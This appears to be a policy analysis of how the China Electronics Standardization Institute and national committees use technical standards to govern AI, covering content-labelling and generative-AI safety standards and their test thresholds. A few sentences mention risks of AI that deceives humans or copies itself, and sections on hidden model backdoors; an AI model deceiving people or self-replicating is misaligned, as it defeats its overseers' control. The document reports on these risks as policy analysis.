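# Standards as an Instrument of Chinese AI Governance: The Approach of the China Electronics Standardization Institute

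## The bodies, the kinds of standard and the ways they bind

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a state research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) that drafts technical standards for electronics, software and artificial intelligence. It runs the offices of the two main national committees that write AI standards. A technical standard sets out common terms, requirements or test methods so that, for example, a buyer can compare two laboratories' test results for the same model. Most Chinese AI standards are voluntary, but officials nonetheless treat them as a tool of governance. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (slides, July 2025) lists regulating the basic order of the industry among the purposes of the national plan for AI standards.

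A voluntary technical document can steer an industry and can become compulsory. How this happens depends largely on who issues the document, its legal type, and whether a regulator or a large customer decides to rely on it.

### CESI and the authorities around it

CESI dates from 1963. According to *China Electronics Standardization institute(CESI)*, a profile page on a United Nations Industrial Development Organization site, it is a public institution directly under MIIT. It began by developing single standards and now also tests products, calibrates instruments, certifies, trains and does industry research. It can therefore write a standard and also sell or supply the test for it.

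MIIT is CESI's only parent, but two other authorities influence its AI work through committees that CESI serves. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), plans and issues national standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the country's binding AI rules. *Who is who in the Chinese standardization* describes SAC as managing the national standards system, MIIT as guiding CESI, and CAC as guiding the cybersecurity committee. It comes from the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), a monitoring project with funding from the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards bodies. Its staff attend many of the meetings and count 17 national technical committees and 14 working groups at CESI, so AI is one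 field among many there.

Two of those committees matter most for AI. One is SC42 (in full SAC/TC28/SC42), the national subcommittee for AI standards, which SAC approved in March 2020. It sits under TC28, the information technology committee, and corresponds to the ISO/IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. By 2025 it had 602 member organisations and 27 working groups, on subjects from chips to steelmaking, according to SESEC's *China’s AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025). The other is MIIT/TC1, MIIT's own newer committee for AI standards within its sector.

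TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most of the standards on AI safety and security. Its work extends well beyond AI, and SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that it has published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security. The committee set up a separate working group on AI security only in spring 2026. The director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory chairs the group, which has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens.

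According to CESI's slides, TC28, mainly through SC42, covers the technology itself: machine learning, computer vision, the software that connects models to chips, AI agents, and uses in industry. On safety and governance, TC28 covers trustworthiness and the management of AI, while TC260 covers the security of generative AI and the identification of AI-made content. The division is not very clear, since in October 2025 SC42 published a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk, which might have been expected from TC260.

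CESI holds the secretariats of both SC42 and TC260. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a news item from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), states this explicitly. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) also places SC42's secretariat within CESI, and its spring 2026 meeting report on TC260 uses "the TC260 Secretariat" and "CESI" interchangeably.

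A secretariat has no power to legislate, and the senior posts show where authority lies. When TC28 began a new term in May 2026, its chair was a vice minister of MIIT, one vice chair was a director-general at SAC, and the secretary-general was a vice president of CESI (SESEC, *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week*, 2026). TC260's political weight comes from CAC. The agenda that SESEC (2026) published for the spring plenary lists an address by a deputy director of CAC, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes TC260 as an organisation under CAC. CESI therefore does the daily work for a committee that in practice answers to CAC rather than to CESI's own ministry. This gives CESI an unusually wide view of what both authorities want, and probably some influence over wording, but others decide whether to make anything binding.

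### The kinds of document

China's Standardization Law defines standards as technical requirements that need to be uniform across a field, and sorts them by issuer into national, sector, local, association and enterprise standards. Only a national standard can be mandatory. Five kinds of document recur in AI governance, two of which, the guiding document and the practice guide, are not on the law's list.

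| Document | Code | Who issues it | Force on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | SAC, on the State Council's authority | Binding |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | SAC | Voluntary |
| National guiding technical document | GB/Z | SAMR and SAC | Voluntary and provisional |
| Sector standard | Varies by sector | A ministry, which files it with SAC | Voluntary |
| Practice guide | A TC260 number | TC260's secretariat | None |

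The law allows a sector standard where an industry needs uniform requirements and no recommended national standard exists. A guiding document suits technology that is still changing too fast for a full standard. On 30 April 2026, SAMR and SAC approved 16 guiding documents in one notice, SAMR's *中华人民共和国国家标准公告* (2026), starting with a framework for grading how intelligent a phone, television or other AI device is.

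Practice guides are the lightest of the five. They show firms how to meet existing rules. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes a May 2026 guide that gathers existing law and common industry practice into a reference, especially for small and medium-sized firms, and creates no new rules.

### What the law requires of a mandatory standard

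The NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2017) is a revision of a 1988 statute, in force since 1 January 2018. (The NPC is the National People's Congress, China's legislature.) Article 10 gives the grounds for a mandatory national standard. The technical requirement must serve at least one of these ends:

- protecting people's health or the safety of life and property
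- national security
- ecological and environmental security
- meeting the basic needs of economic and social management

The last ground is so broad that a determined ministry could probably fit almost any AI rule under it. The grounds themselves therefore do little to limit what can become mandatory, and procedure limits it more.

The ministry or other State Council department responsible for the field proposes a mandatory national standard, organises the drafting, collects comments and arranges the technical review. SAC decides whether to accept the project, numbers the standard and notifies foreign governments where trade rules require it. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves the standard or authorises another body to do so. Under SAMR's 2020 measures on mandatory national standards (*强制性国家标准管理办法*), that body is SAC. A ministry may entrust the drafting to a technical committee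 such as SC42 or TC260, through which CESI can take part. Firms and citizens may suggest a project but cannot start one.

Under SAMR's measures, every technical requirement in a mandatory standard must be binding and verifiable. Advice that a developer consider fairness could therefore appear in a recommended standard but not in a mandatory one. The draft must normally stay open for public comment for at least 60 days, and the people who wrote it may not carry out the technical review. The published foreword names the department in charge but not the drafting organisations, so the text of a mandatory standard may not show that CESI helped write it. Readers can look up the drafting organisations on the national standards platform.

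Article 8 of the measures matters most for AI. It requires every mandatory standard to have a supervising department that can punish violations under an existing law, administrative regulation or departmental rule. A standard cannot create penalties itself, so if no statute or regulation covers the conduct, a ministry has to find or create one first.

The measures normally allow two years from the project plan to the final draft, with an extension of up to one more year, and about two months for approval. A standard can therefore take more than three years to prepare without anyone missing a deadline, which is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

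Breaking a mandatory standard has serious consequences on paper. Article 25 of the law prohibits producing, selling, importing or providing products or services that don't comply. A firm that does so owes civil liability to those it harms, and the authorities publish the violation and enter it in the firm's credit record. Article 37 leaves penalties to other statutes, such as those on product quality and consumer protection, and to criminal law in grave cases. For exports, the contract with the buyer determines the technical requirements.

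### Three ways a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct way to make a recommended standard binding is to replace it with a mandatory one. Suppose a recommended standard describes how a household robot should stop when it touches a person, with a test that requires the force to fall below a limit within half a second. Careful manufacturers follow it, but cheap ones do not. After several injuries, MIIT proposes a mandatory standard containing the same test, SAC issues it, and from the starting date no shop may sell a robot that fails. The engineering hardly changes, and by then the industry has had years to learn the test and the ministry years to see whether it works.

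At SC42's meeting in December 2025, SESEC heard experts explain that the guiding documents on AI agents would go through a pilot phase, after which they might become voluntary national standards or, where warranted, mandatory ones. The experts said much the same of the device-grading series. This is good evidence that committee members see this path as an option, but SESEC reports no commitment to use it for any particular document.

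A law or regulator can also leave the standard voluntary and use it as the test of compliance. Suppose a CAC rule requires chatbot providers to take "effective measures" against harmful advice to children but does not define "effective". A recommended standard lists 500 test questions and sets the pass mark at acceptable answers to 95 per cent of them. When a provider applies to launch, officials ask for its score. Providers may legally use another method, but they would have to persuade the officials that it is just as good, so most would use the standard's test.

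A real scheme for internet-connected home cameras works on this principle, though it concerns cybersecurity generally and was still in draft in spring 2026. CAC proposed a security label for connected products in November 2025 and chose cameras as the first category. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide as the basis for testing, and within weeks a TC260 working group was discussing a national standard built on it. The practice guide, the lightest kind of document, had therefore acquired a regulatory function before any standard existed. Giving documents force in this way also avoids the slow procedure for mandatory standards, which may be much of its appeal to a regulator.

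Finally, buyers and certifiers can demand compliance. In a third invented case, a group of public hospitals buying software to summarise patient records accepts bids only from firms certified under a recommended standard for medical language models. A start-up without the certificate cannot sell to those hospitals, even though its product is legal and no regulator has intervened.

CESI's 2025 slides describe LMBench, a benchmark and set of tools for evaluating large models, which CESI links to a list of national standards that includes the GB/T 45288 series on large models. By its own account, CESI had used LMBench to evaluate models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile, and had produced a general whitelist from the results to support state-owned enterprises. It was also helping to select base models for Sinopec, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid,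 three of the largest state-owned companies. CESI promotes the benchmark as a "critical reference" for choosing models. This is not a purchasing requirement, but a developer that wants state-owned companies as customers has a strong reason to do well on CESI's tests, whatever the legal status of the standards behind them.

The Standardization Law strengthens this commercial pressure. Firms must disclose which standards they apply, and Articles 27 and 36 make them civilly liable if their products or services don't meet those standards. A company may ignore a recommended standard, but if it publicly adopts one to win a contract, it must then comply.

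### The sequence to test

These mechanisms suggest a four-step pattern. On this reading, CESI and its committees first argue for standards in a white paper, a discussion document with no legal force. The ministries then publish a standards system, an official plan that sorts existing and future standards into categories and sets priorities. Next, committees write the individual standards, most of which are voluntary. Finally, the state makes the important ones mandatory.

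The documents include white papers, such as CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), government guidelines, such as MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), and standards, such as SC42's series on large models. MIIT issued its guidelines jointly with CAC, SAC and the state planning commission. A mandatory standard for labelling AI-made content took effect in September 2025, and CAC has proposed another for AI agents.

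It is less clear whether anyone planned the whole sequence. The experts at SC42 spoke only about its last steps. The Carnegie Endowment's analysts suggested that a framework on AI risks that TC260 helped to release could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, but this is a cautious forecast by outsiders about one document. The sequence is best treated as a hypothesis. It would gain support if the same requirement appeared in a white paper, then a plan, then a voluntary standard and finally a mandatory one.

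Alternatively, a new CAC regulation may be the deciding factor in creating a mandatory standard, with the committees supplying technical detail afterwards or alongside it. This is plausible because Article 8 of SAMR's measures requires a mandatory standard to have a legal basis for punishment. If this explanation is right, mandatory standards should follow CAC's regulatory calendar closely, and some should appear without an earlier voluntary version.

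## 2017 to 2021: the case for steering AI by standards

### The 2017 plan and its timetable

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is mainly about research and industry, but it also gives standards a prominent place. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), an analysis for the American think tank New America, counts 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan, nearly as many as of the word for "policy".

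The plan bases AI standards on the principles of security, availability, interoperability and traceability. The State Council wanted China to gradually develop standards for AI's common foundations, interoperability, industrial uses, and cybersecurity and privacy. It also wanted industry associations in fields such as autonomous driving and service robots to write standards faster.

The timetable puts technical standards well ahead of a general body of AI law. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* (2017), a full translation by a project on Chinese technology policy, gives these targets:

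- by 2020, initial technical standards for AI, and the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas
- by 2025, an initial set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security
- by 2030, more comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms

This order only loosely fits the idea of a move from soft to binding rules, because the timetable does not link the standards to the later laws, and some regulations were also due by 2020. Standards may have come early simply because committees can write them without waiting for legislators. The plan gives companies the primary role in developing standards for commercial products, while government handles planning, market regulation and rules on ethics.

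CESI's parent ministry, MIIT, followed in December 2017 with a three-year action plan for the AI industry, which DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* translates. In it, MIIT proposed a system of standards for the industry and a system for evaluating AI products.

### CESI's case in 2018

CESI published its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* in January 2018, under the guidance of a department of SAC. Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* (2018) describes it as 98 pages long, with contributions from about 30 institutes, universities and companies. The contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Ding and colleagues note that most of the drafters came from the private sector and that major civil society groups were absent.

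In the same month, SAC set up a national group to coordinate AI standards across the existing committees (SC42 did not yet exist) and placed the group's secretariat at CESI. CESI was therefore arguing for more AI standards just as it took over the office that would coordinate them. Its arguments were partly a case for its own work, though that doesn't make them wrong.

CESI makes four arguments, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’* (2018). The first, a commercial one, is that standards put research results into a fixed form that other firms can build on, so new technology spreads faster. CESI gives no example here, and a standard that fixes a method too early can also hold a field back. Ding and colleagues warn that China's assertive approach might lock in particular technologies and stifle competition.

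The argument from product quality is more concrete. If face recognition systems, smart speakers or service robots are poor, common specifications give laboratories a basis for testing them. This argument depends mostly on conformity testing, and CESI accordingly recommended public platforms for it.

CESI illustrates user safety with the "trolley problem" (whom a driverless car should endanger when every choice endangers someone) and the privacy of fingerprints on Apple phones. A standard can handle the fingerprint case well, because a committee can specify how a phone must store the data and a laboratory can check that it does. Standards are poorly suited to the trolley problem, because people disagree about the right answer and no test method will settle the disagreement.

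CESI's last argument is that standards would promote fair competition. Large firms tie users to their own deep learning frameworks (the software in which developers build and train models), which makes it hard to move data elsewhere. Common interfaces would let products from different makers work together and help prevent monopoly. The leading frameworks of the time, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook, so this argument also suited Chinese industrial policy.

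CESI also wrote in the white paper that AI systems directly affecting human safety should be regulated and evaluated, through standards and other means, before they come into wide use. It did not say who would have the power to stop a system's release.

### The safety chapter

The white paper's chapter on safety, ethics and privacy starts from the autonomy of AI. Once a system is running, it makes decisions without further instructions, and its designers may be unable to predict the risks accurately. CESI then draws a contrast with nuclear technology, which needs heavy infrastructure. People with the right skills can make AI products anywhere with ordinary computers, and outsiders can neither track how the programs run nor easily control how they spread. (This describes copying and running a model better than it describes training a very large one.)

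CESI concludes from this that traditional controls will not be enough and that regulators must also consider ethical requirements. A system's initial settings influence which goals it pursues, so its design goals must agree with the "interests, ethics, and morals of most humans". CESI argues that the system's algorithms can then make relatively safe decisions even in unfamiliar surroundings.

CESI does not explain how anyone would verify that design goals match human interests. Technical requirements in a mandatory standard must be verifiable, so this one could not be included until someone turned it into tests, such as a set of situations with acceptable and unacceptable responses. The chapter's other proposals are easier to write as rules. CESI wants clear rights and obligations for developers, manufacturers, service providers and users, and it argues that a person's consent alone should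 not justify collecting and using their data. It also warns that government departments may misuse personal data.

Throughout the chapter, CESI discusses policies, laws and standards together. It gives standards no special role and never says that a voluntary standard should later become law.

### The 2018 framework and its urgent list

CESI sorted AI standards into six groups: foundations, platforms and support, key technologies, products and services, applications, and safety and ethics. The last group applies across the other five. CESI judged that existing safety and ethics standards mostly covered particular uses, such as biometrics and autonomous driving, and that few dealt with the safety of AI itself.

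The white paper also lists standards that China urgently needed. Ding and colleagues count 23, but a Chinese version of the table has 31 entries. CESI posted files of the paper online on both 18 and 24 January, which may explain the difference. In the longer table, eight entries concern speech interaction and smart speakers, four concern computer vision and four concern the platforms on which AI runs. Only one, on monitoring for threats, comes under security, though another covers safety tests for virtual reality headsets, and none deals with ethics. CESI's immediate priorities were therefore much more industrial than its safety chapter suggests.

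TC260 filled part of the gap. Its working group on big data security initiated the 2019 white paper on AI security (*anquan*, which covers both safety and security), and CESI published it on its website. The paper concentrates on the security of AI itself. Its preface links the subject to a speech in which Xi Jinping asked for AI to be secure, reliable and controllable, and calls stronger security standardisation "the only way to ensure the security of AI". This is better read as advocacy by a standards body, since taken literally it leaves no role for legislation or safety research.

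### From an institute's framework to a state plan

In August 2020, SAC, CAC, MIIT, the science ministry and the state planning commission issued an official standards system for AI. According to SESEC (2020), people still saw CESI's white paper as a professional institute's report, usable only as a general reference, even though CESI had written it under SAC's guidance. The new system carried the authority of central regulators, including CAC, and SESEC judged its framework a significant refinement of CESI's.

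The refinement consists mostly of splitting two of CESI's groups:

| CESI's framework, 2018 | Five agencies' system, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Basic general-purpose standards |
| Platforms and support | Supporting technology and products; basic software and hardware platforms |
| Key technologies | Key general-purpose technologies; key niche technologies |
| Products and services | Products and services |
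| Applications | Industry applications |
| Safety and ethics | Security and ethics |

CESI later said that it led the work on the official system, which would explain the resemblance. The resemblance is good evidence that a white paper can serve as preparation for a state plan, but weaker evidence that the ministries independently found CESI's arguments convincing.

The new wording in the last row matters more than the extra groups. In 2018 CESI wrote that safety and ethics standards would support the development of AI. The Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) states that their purpose is to "establish a compliance system for AI". Under the guidelines, security standards could cover door locks, speakers, customer service and other products that were already in wide use or urgently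 needed protection, while ethics work would focus on fields such as healthcare, transport and emergency rescue. The guidelines do not specify whether compliance would be voluntary.

The agencies planned preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and an initial standards system with a testing platform by 2023. The State Council had wanted initial technical standards by 2020, so the work had probably fallen behind, though the two targets are not identical.

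### What CESI added in 2021

CESI's second general white paper on AI standards, *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, repeats much of the earlier case about innovation and quality. It adds the explicit claim that standardisation has a fundamental and leading role in modernising "the national governance system and governance capabilities", a standard phrase of Party policy. CESI also wrote that standardisation makes "government management and market supervision" more scientific and orderly.

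CESI does not explain how standards would support market supervision, but an inspector could use a voluntary standard to test compliance, for example by checking whether a face recognition product is accurate enough. The sentence on market supervision appears in a paragraph about the healthy development of industry, so CESI was also presenting orderly supervision as good for business.

CESI also argued that standardisation can address the tendency of ethics and safety standards to lag behind technology. In 2018 it had listed this lag among the problems facing standards work and expected it to cause disputes. By 2021 CESI was citing the lag as a reason to do more of that work. The argument is a little circular, because the proposed remedy for late standards is more standards, and it holds only if committees can write them faster than the technology changes.

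In the 2021 paper, CESI also described the European Union as strengthening supervision "through standards and legislation", and noted the AI Act that the Commission had proposed that April. CESI therefore knew of a model in which standards support binding law, but it did not recommend mandatory standards for China. Its five recommendations concern coordination, key standards, pilot schemes with compliance assessment, de facto standards and international work.

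CESI calls de facto standards, which dominate through use rather than legal force, the "assassin's mace" of industrial competition, a Chinese expression for a decisive weapon. It recommends that China create such standards by tying them to large projects and open-source communities, and by promoting them through consulting, training, testing and product certification. CESI offers several of these services itself, so the recommendation also serves its institutional interest.

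### China Standards 2035 and the 2021 Outline

While CESI was making the case for AI standards, SAC was reconsidering standards policy as a whole. In 2018, SAC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state advisory body, began a research project called China Standards 2035 on the long-term strategy for standards in every field. The project ended in January 2020, and no plan with that name appeared. A second study, on a national standardisation strategy, continued the work, and in October 2021 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Standardization Development Outline.

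By then, foreign commentators had read a great deal into the project. In spring 2020 the American consultancy Horizon Advisory presented it as a blueprint for setting the world's technical rules, and press reports suggested that publication was close. Sceptics replied that it was a research exercise and that much of the alarm rested on SAC's routine work plan for the year. The sceptics were right about the document, but the commentators had a better case about China's ambition, since the Outline does seek a larger Chinese role in international standards. The Outline is also a broad domestic reform in which AI is one field among many.

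Two of the Outline's aims for 2025 bear on governance. One was to extend the use of standards from mainly industry and trade to the whole economy and society. The other was to cut the average time for making a national standard to under 18 months, which addresses the slowness that makes standards hard to use for AI. Neither aim involved making voluntary standards mandatory.

### Regulation, industry or influence abroad

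The strongest statement that these standards were a form of governance came from outside China. Ding and two colleagues wrote in 2018 that domestic standards "act more like a form of regulation", because auditors can check companies against them even where they are not formally binding. They did not predict that the AI standards would become compulsory.

In the same article they judged that technical standards in AI policy were mainly meant to promote economic development. The two statements are compatible, since a measure with an industrial purpose can still constrain firms. But they count against treating the white papers as the first step in a regulatory plan.

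The preface to CESI (2018) supports the industrial reading. It calls standards the "commanding heights of industry competition" and argues that China, starting level with other countries, could seize them if it moved quickly. This ambition has direct commercial value because holders of patents that a standard requires can collect royalties from other firms.

The international motive is equally clear. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, read the 2017 plan as aiming to make China the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI. In April 2018 the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee held its first meeting in Beijing, where a delegation led by a CESI vice president presented the white paper. A Huawei director chaired the subcommittee and a CESI official led one of its study groups, though ANSI won the contest for the secretariat. Chinese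 media celebrated a gain in the country's "right to speak", or influence over the terms of international debate. Ding and colleagues trace this concern with influence to China's absence when others set the rules of the early internet.

Industrial and international motives probably dominated in 2017 and 2018, with governance becoming more important in 2020 and 2021. The choice of projects changed less than the language. Of the ten standards that CESI singled out for early work in 2021, eight deal with matters such as hardware compatibility, server performance and data labelling. The other two cover privacy in machine learning and the assessment of AI risk.

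One of the ten, a standard for representing and compressing neural networks, can be traced through the whole period. It was on the urgent list in 2018, partly so that users could move their data without being tied to a platform. Chinese representatives raised the subject at the Beijing meeting, the five agencies included it in their 2020 system, and by 2021 a national standard was being drafted. This path from white paper to plan to standard fits the hypothesis, but the standard concerns interoperability, not safety. The nearest safety equivalent was the risk assessment model, which grades AI products on points such as bias, privacy and controllability. In 2021 it was still a draft association standard, and no regulator backed it.

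## 2022 to 2025: how standards for generative AI gained binding force

AI standards became much harder for Chinese companies to ignore once CAC began to regulate generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Companies must label AI-made content in the format set by a mandatory national standard. They must also assess the safety of many public AI services, and the tests for this are in a national standard that is still formally voluntary.

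### Content labels

In November 2022 CAC and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for using AI to generate or alter text, voices, faces and scenes. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA, an American archive of AI laws, has an English copy, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 17 requires a conspicuous label wherever a service might mislead the public, for example by swapping faces or imitating a voice. Article 16 requires providers to attach a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use, and Article 18 forbids anyone to remove the label or the mark. The articles don't specify a size, wording or file format, so two companies could comply in different ways.

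In July 2023 CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which repeat the labelling duty by referring to the deep synthesis rules. The Measures took effect on 15 August, and ten days later TC260 released a practice guide on labelling. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the guide as detailed technical guidance for meeting the existing duty.

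CAC published draft labelling measures in September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024). SAC issued the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, on 28 February 2025. CAC, MIIT and two other agencies issued the final measures in March, and both took effect on 1 September. The change from practice guide to mandatory standard took 18 months, or two years counting to the date the standard took effect. This is fast for a procedure that can take more than three years.

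The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) separates visible labels from hidden ones. A visible text label must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". Written content can instead carry a small "AI" mark, like a trademark sign. A video must show the label on its opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

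The hidden label is metadata, descriptive data stored inside the file. When someone makes a video with an AI tool, the tool writes code 1 (AI-made) into the file, with the tool provider's name and a unique number. If the user posts the video on a social platform, the platform reads the code, shows viewers a notice, and adds its own name and number. If the metadata is missing, the platform enters code 2 (possibly AI-made) when the user declares that AI made the video, or code 3 (suspected) when the user declares nothing but the platform detects traces of AI. The platform's duties come from Article 6 of the measures (AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025)), and the codes come from the standard.

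The mandatory text differs from the 2023 guide in several ways:

| | Practice guide, 2023 | GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text on images and video | At least 0.3% of the screen, or 20 pixels high | Height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Hidden watermark | Required in images, video and audio | Allowed but not required |
| Metadata | Provider, time, content number | AI status, provider and its number, platform and its number |

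The mandatory standard requires larger visible labels than the guide did. On a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the text must now be at least 54 pixels tall, up from 20 in the guide. The rules for hidden labels, however, became less demanding. The guide required any five seconds of a generated video to contain a complete watermark, which is a signal spread through the image or sound itself. The mandatory standard requires only metadata, which a user can lose by taking a screenshot.

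Yu Yonghe, who heads CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, explained the choice in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Yu wrote that watermarks are robust but too complex for the many small and medium-sized platforms. A mandatory standard has to be feasible for nearly every firm, not only the capable ones for which a voluntary guide can describe good practice, so the state may have to weaken a requirement before making it binding.

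CESI's role in this case is hard to establish because the foreword names only the department in charge, as is usual for a mandatory standard. That department is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that shares its staff with CAC. A draft practice guide on another AI subject, issued by TC260's secretariat in January 2026, lists CESI first among the drafters. CESI runs that secretariat, so it probably contributed to the 2023 guide too.

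Yu reports that four months after the rules took effect, the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and the main social platforms had added notices to 220 million. These are the regulator's own preliminary figures, and they don't measure how much AI-made content went unlabelled.

### Safety tests

The safety requirements also began with a binding rule. The Interim Measures, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require providers to use lawful training data, prevent discrimination and keep out content that the law forbids, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which probably includes most public chatbots.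 The Measures do not specify what a service must achieve to pass the assessment.

TC260 provided one on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a technical document that ranks below a national standard. A draft national standard followed that May, and SAC issued the final text, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. CESI is the first-named drafter of both TC260-003 and the final standard. The 41 organisations that drafted the final standard also include companies that have to pass the tests, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

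The tests rest on a list of 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets these thresholds:

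| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
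| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent requirement applies to the model's output before any outside filter removes bad answers, so a provider can't meet it just by adding a keyword filter to an unsafe model. The provider must also maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and refresh its question banks every month.

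The last two tests are paired because a model that declined every question would score perfectly on those it should refuse. The standard therefore also limits wrongful refusals to 15 in a sample of 300. The bank of questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Otherwise, developers could easily avoid political trouble by making the model refuse any question about China.

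Only the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass rate appear in the main requirements. The other thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods, so even a firm that adopts the standard has some freedom in how it shows compliance.

The final standard, GB/T 45654, added sections on hidden backdoors in models and on models that run on a user's own device. Its requirements omit the advice in TC260-003 that providers watch for long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and for the use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks it lists mentions these dangers either. One likely reason is that the advice was general and had no test attached. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, interprets the standards as mainly a response to official worries about content that the Communist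 Party finds objectionable. The order and number of the listed risks support that interpretation.

### How filing makes the voluntary standard hard to avoid

GB/T 45654 is a voluntary standard, and no provision makes it compulsory. Its force comes from the filing that Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires, in which the regulator uses the standard to judge compliance with a binding rule.

The official texts openly link the standards to filing. TC260-003 states that providers going through filing should assess themselves by its methods and submit the report. GB/T 45654 drops that instruction, but its introduction states that it supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation", and its scope clause says the responsible authorities may use it as a reference. An official who receives a filing can therefore assess it against a national standard written for that purpose,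 with numerical pass marks.

Other rules make it harder to operate without a filing. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing, and to act against services that break the rules, removing them if necessary. Article 19 requires providers to display their filing number. TC260-003 added pressure from within the industry by requiring anyone who builds on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to choose one that has been filed, but the final standard's chapter on model safety omits this clause. Article 21 of the Interim Measures allows the authorities to suspend a service if its provider breaks the Measures and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious.

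A start-up that wants to offer a public chatbot can legally ignore GB/T 45654, but it still needs a security assessment and a filing, and its app store will check for both. Running the standard's tests is almost certainly the easiest way to meet these requirements. The same company could build a tool for its own staff without meeting them, because Article 2 of the Measures exempts services that are not open to the public.

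These texts show that the authorities have linked the standard to filing, but not how strictly officials apply it or whether they ever accept a service that misses a threshold. CSET doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow every guideline. That doubt seems strongest for the parts that are hard to check from outside, such as consent for personal information in training data, and weakest for the question tests, which an official can repeat.

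### Law first, then standards

If voluntary standards prepare the way for law, the standards should come first. In both of these cases the binding rule did:

| | Content labels | Safety of generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Deep synthesis rules, November 2022 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
| First technical document | Practice guide, August 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 |
| National standard | GB 45438-2025 (mandatory), February 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 (recommended), April 2025 |

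Labelling moved from a voluntary text to a mandatory one, as the four-stage hypothesis predicts. But companies already had to label content when TC260 wrote its guide, so only a particular way of labelling became compulsory in 2025.

The people closest to the system also describe it from the top down. Yu calls it "1+1+N": one set of measures sets the administrative requirements, one mandatory standard specifies the method, and several practice guides give technical solutions. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reported that TC260 issued six of those guides in late August 2025, days before the rules took effect. Zou Xiaoxiang, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described the 2025 texts as a more detailed and technical version of the labelling principles in the 2022 rules. On safety, Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the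 Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches the draft's chapters on training data to specific articles of the Interim Measures.

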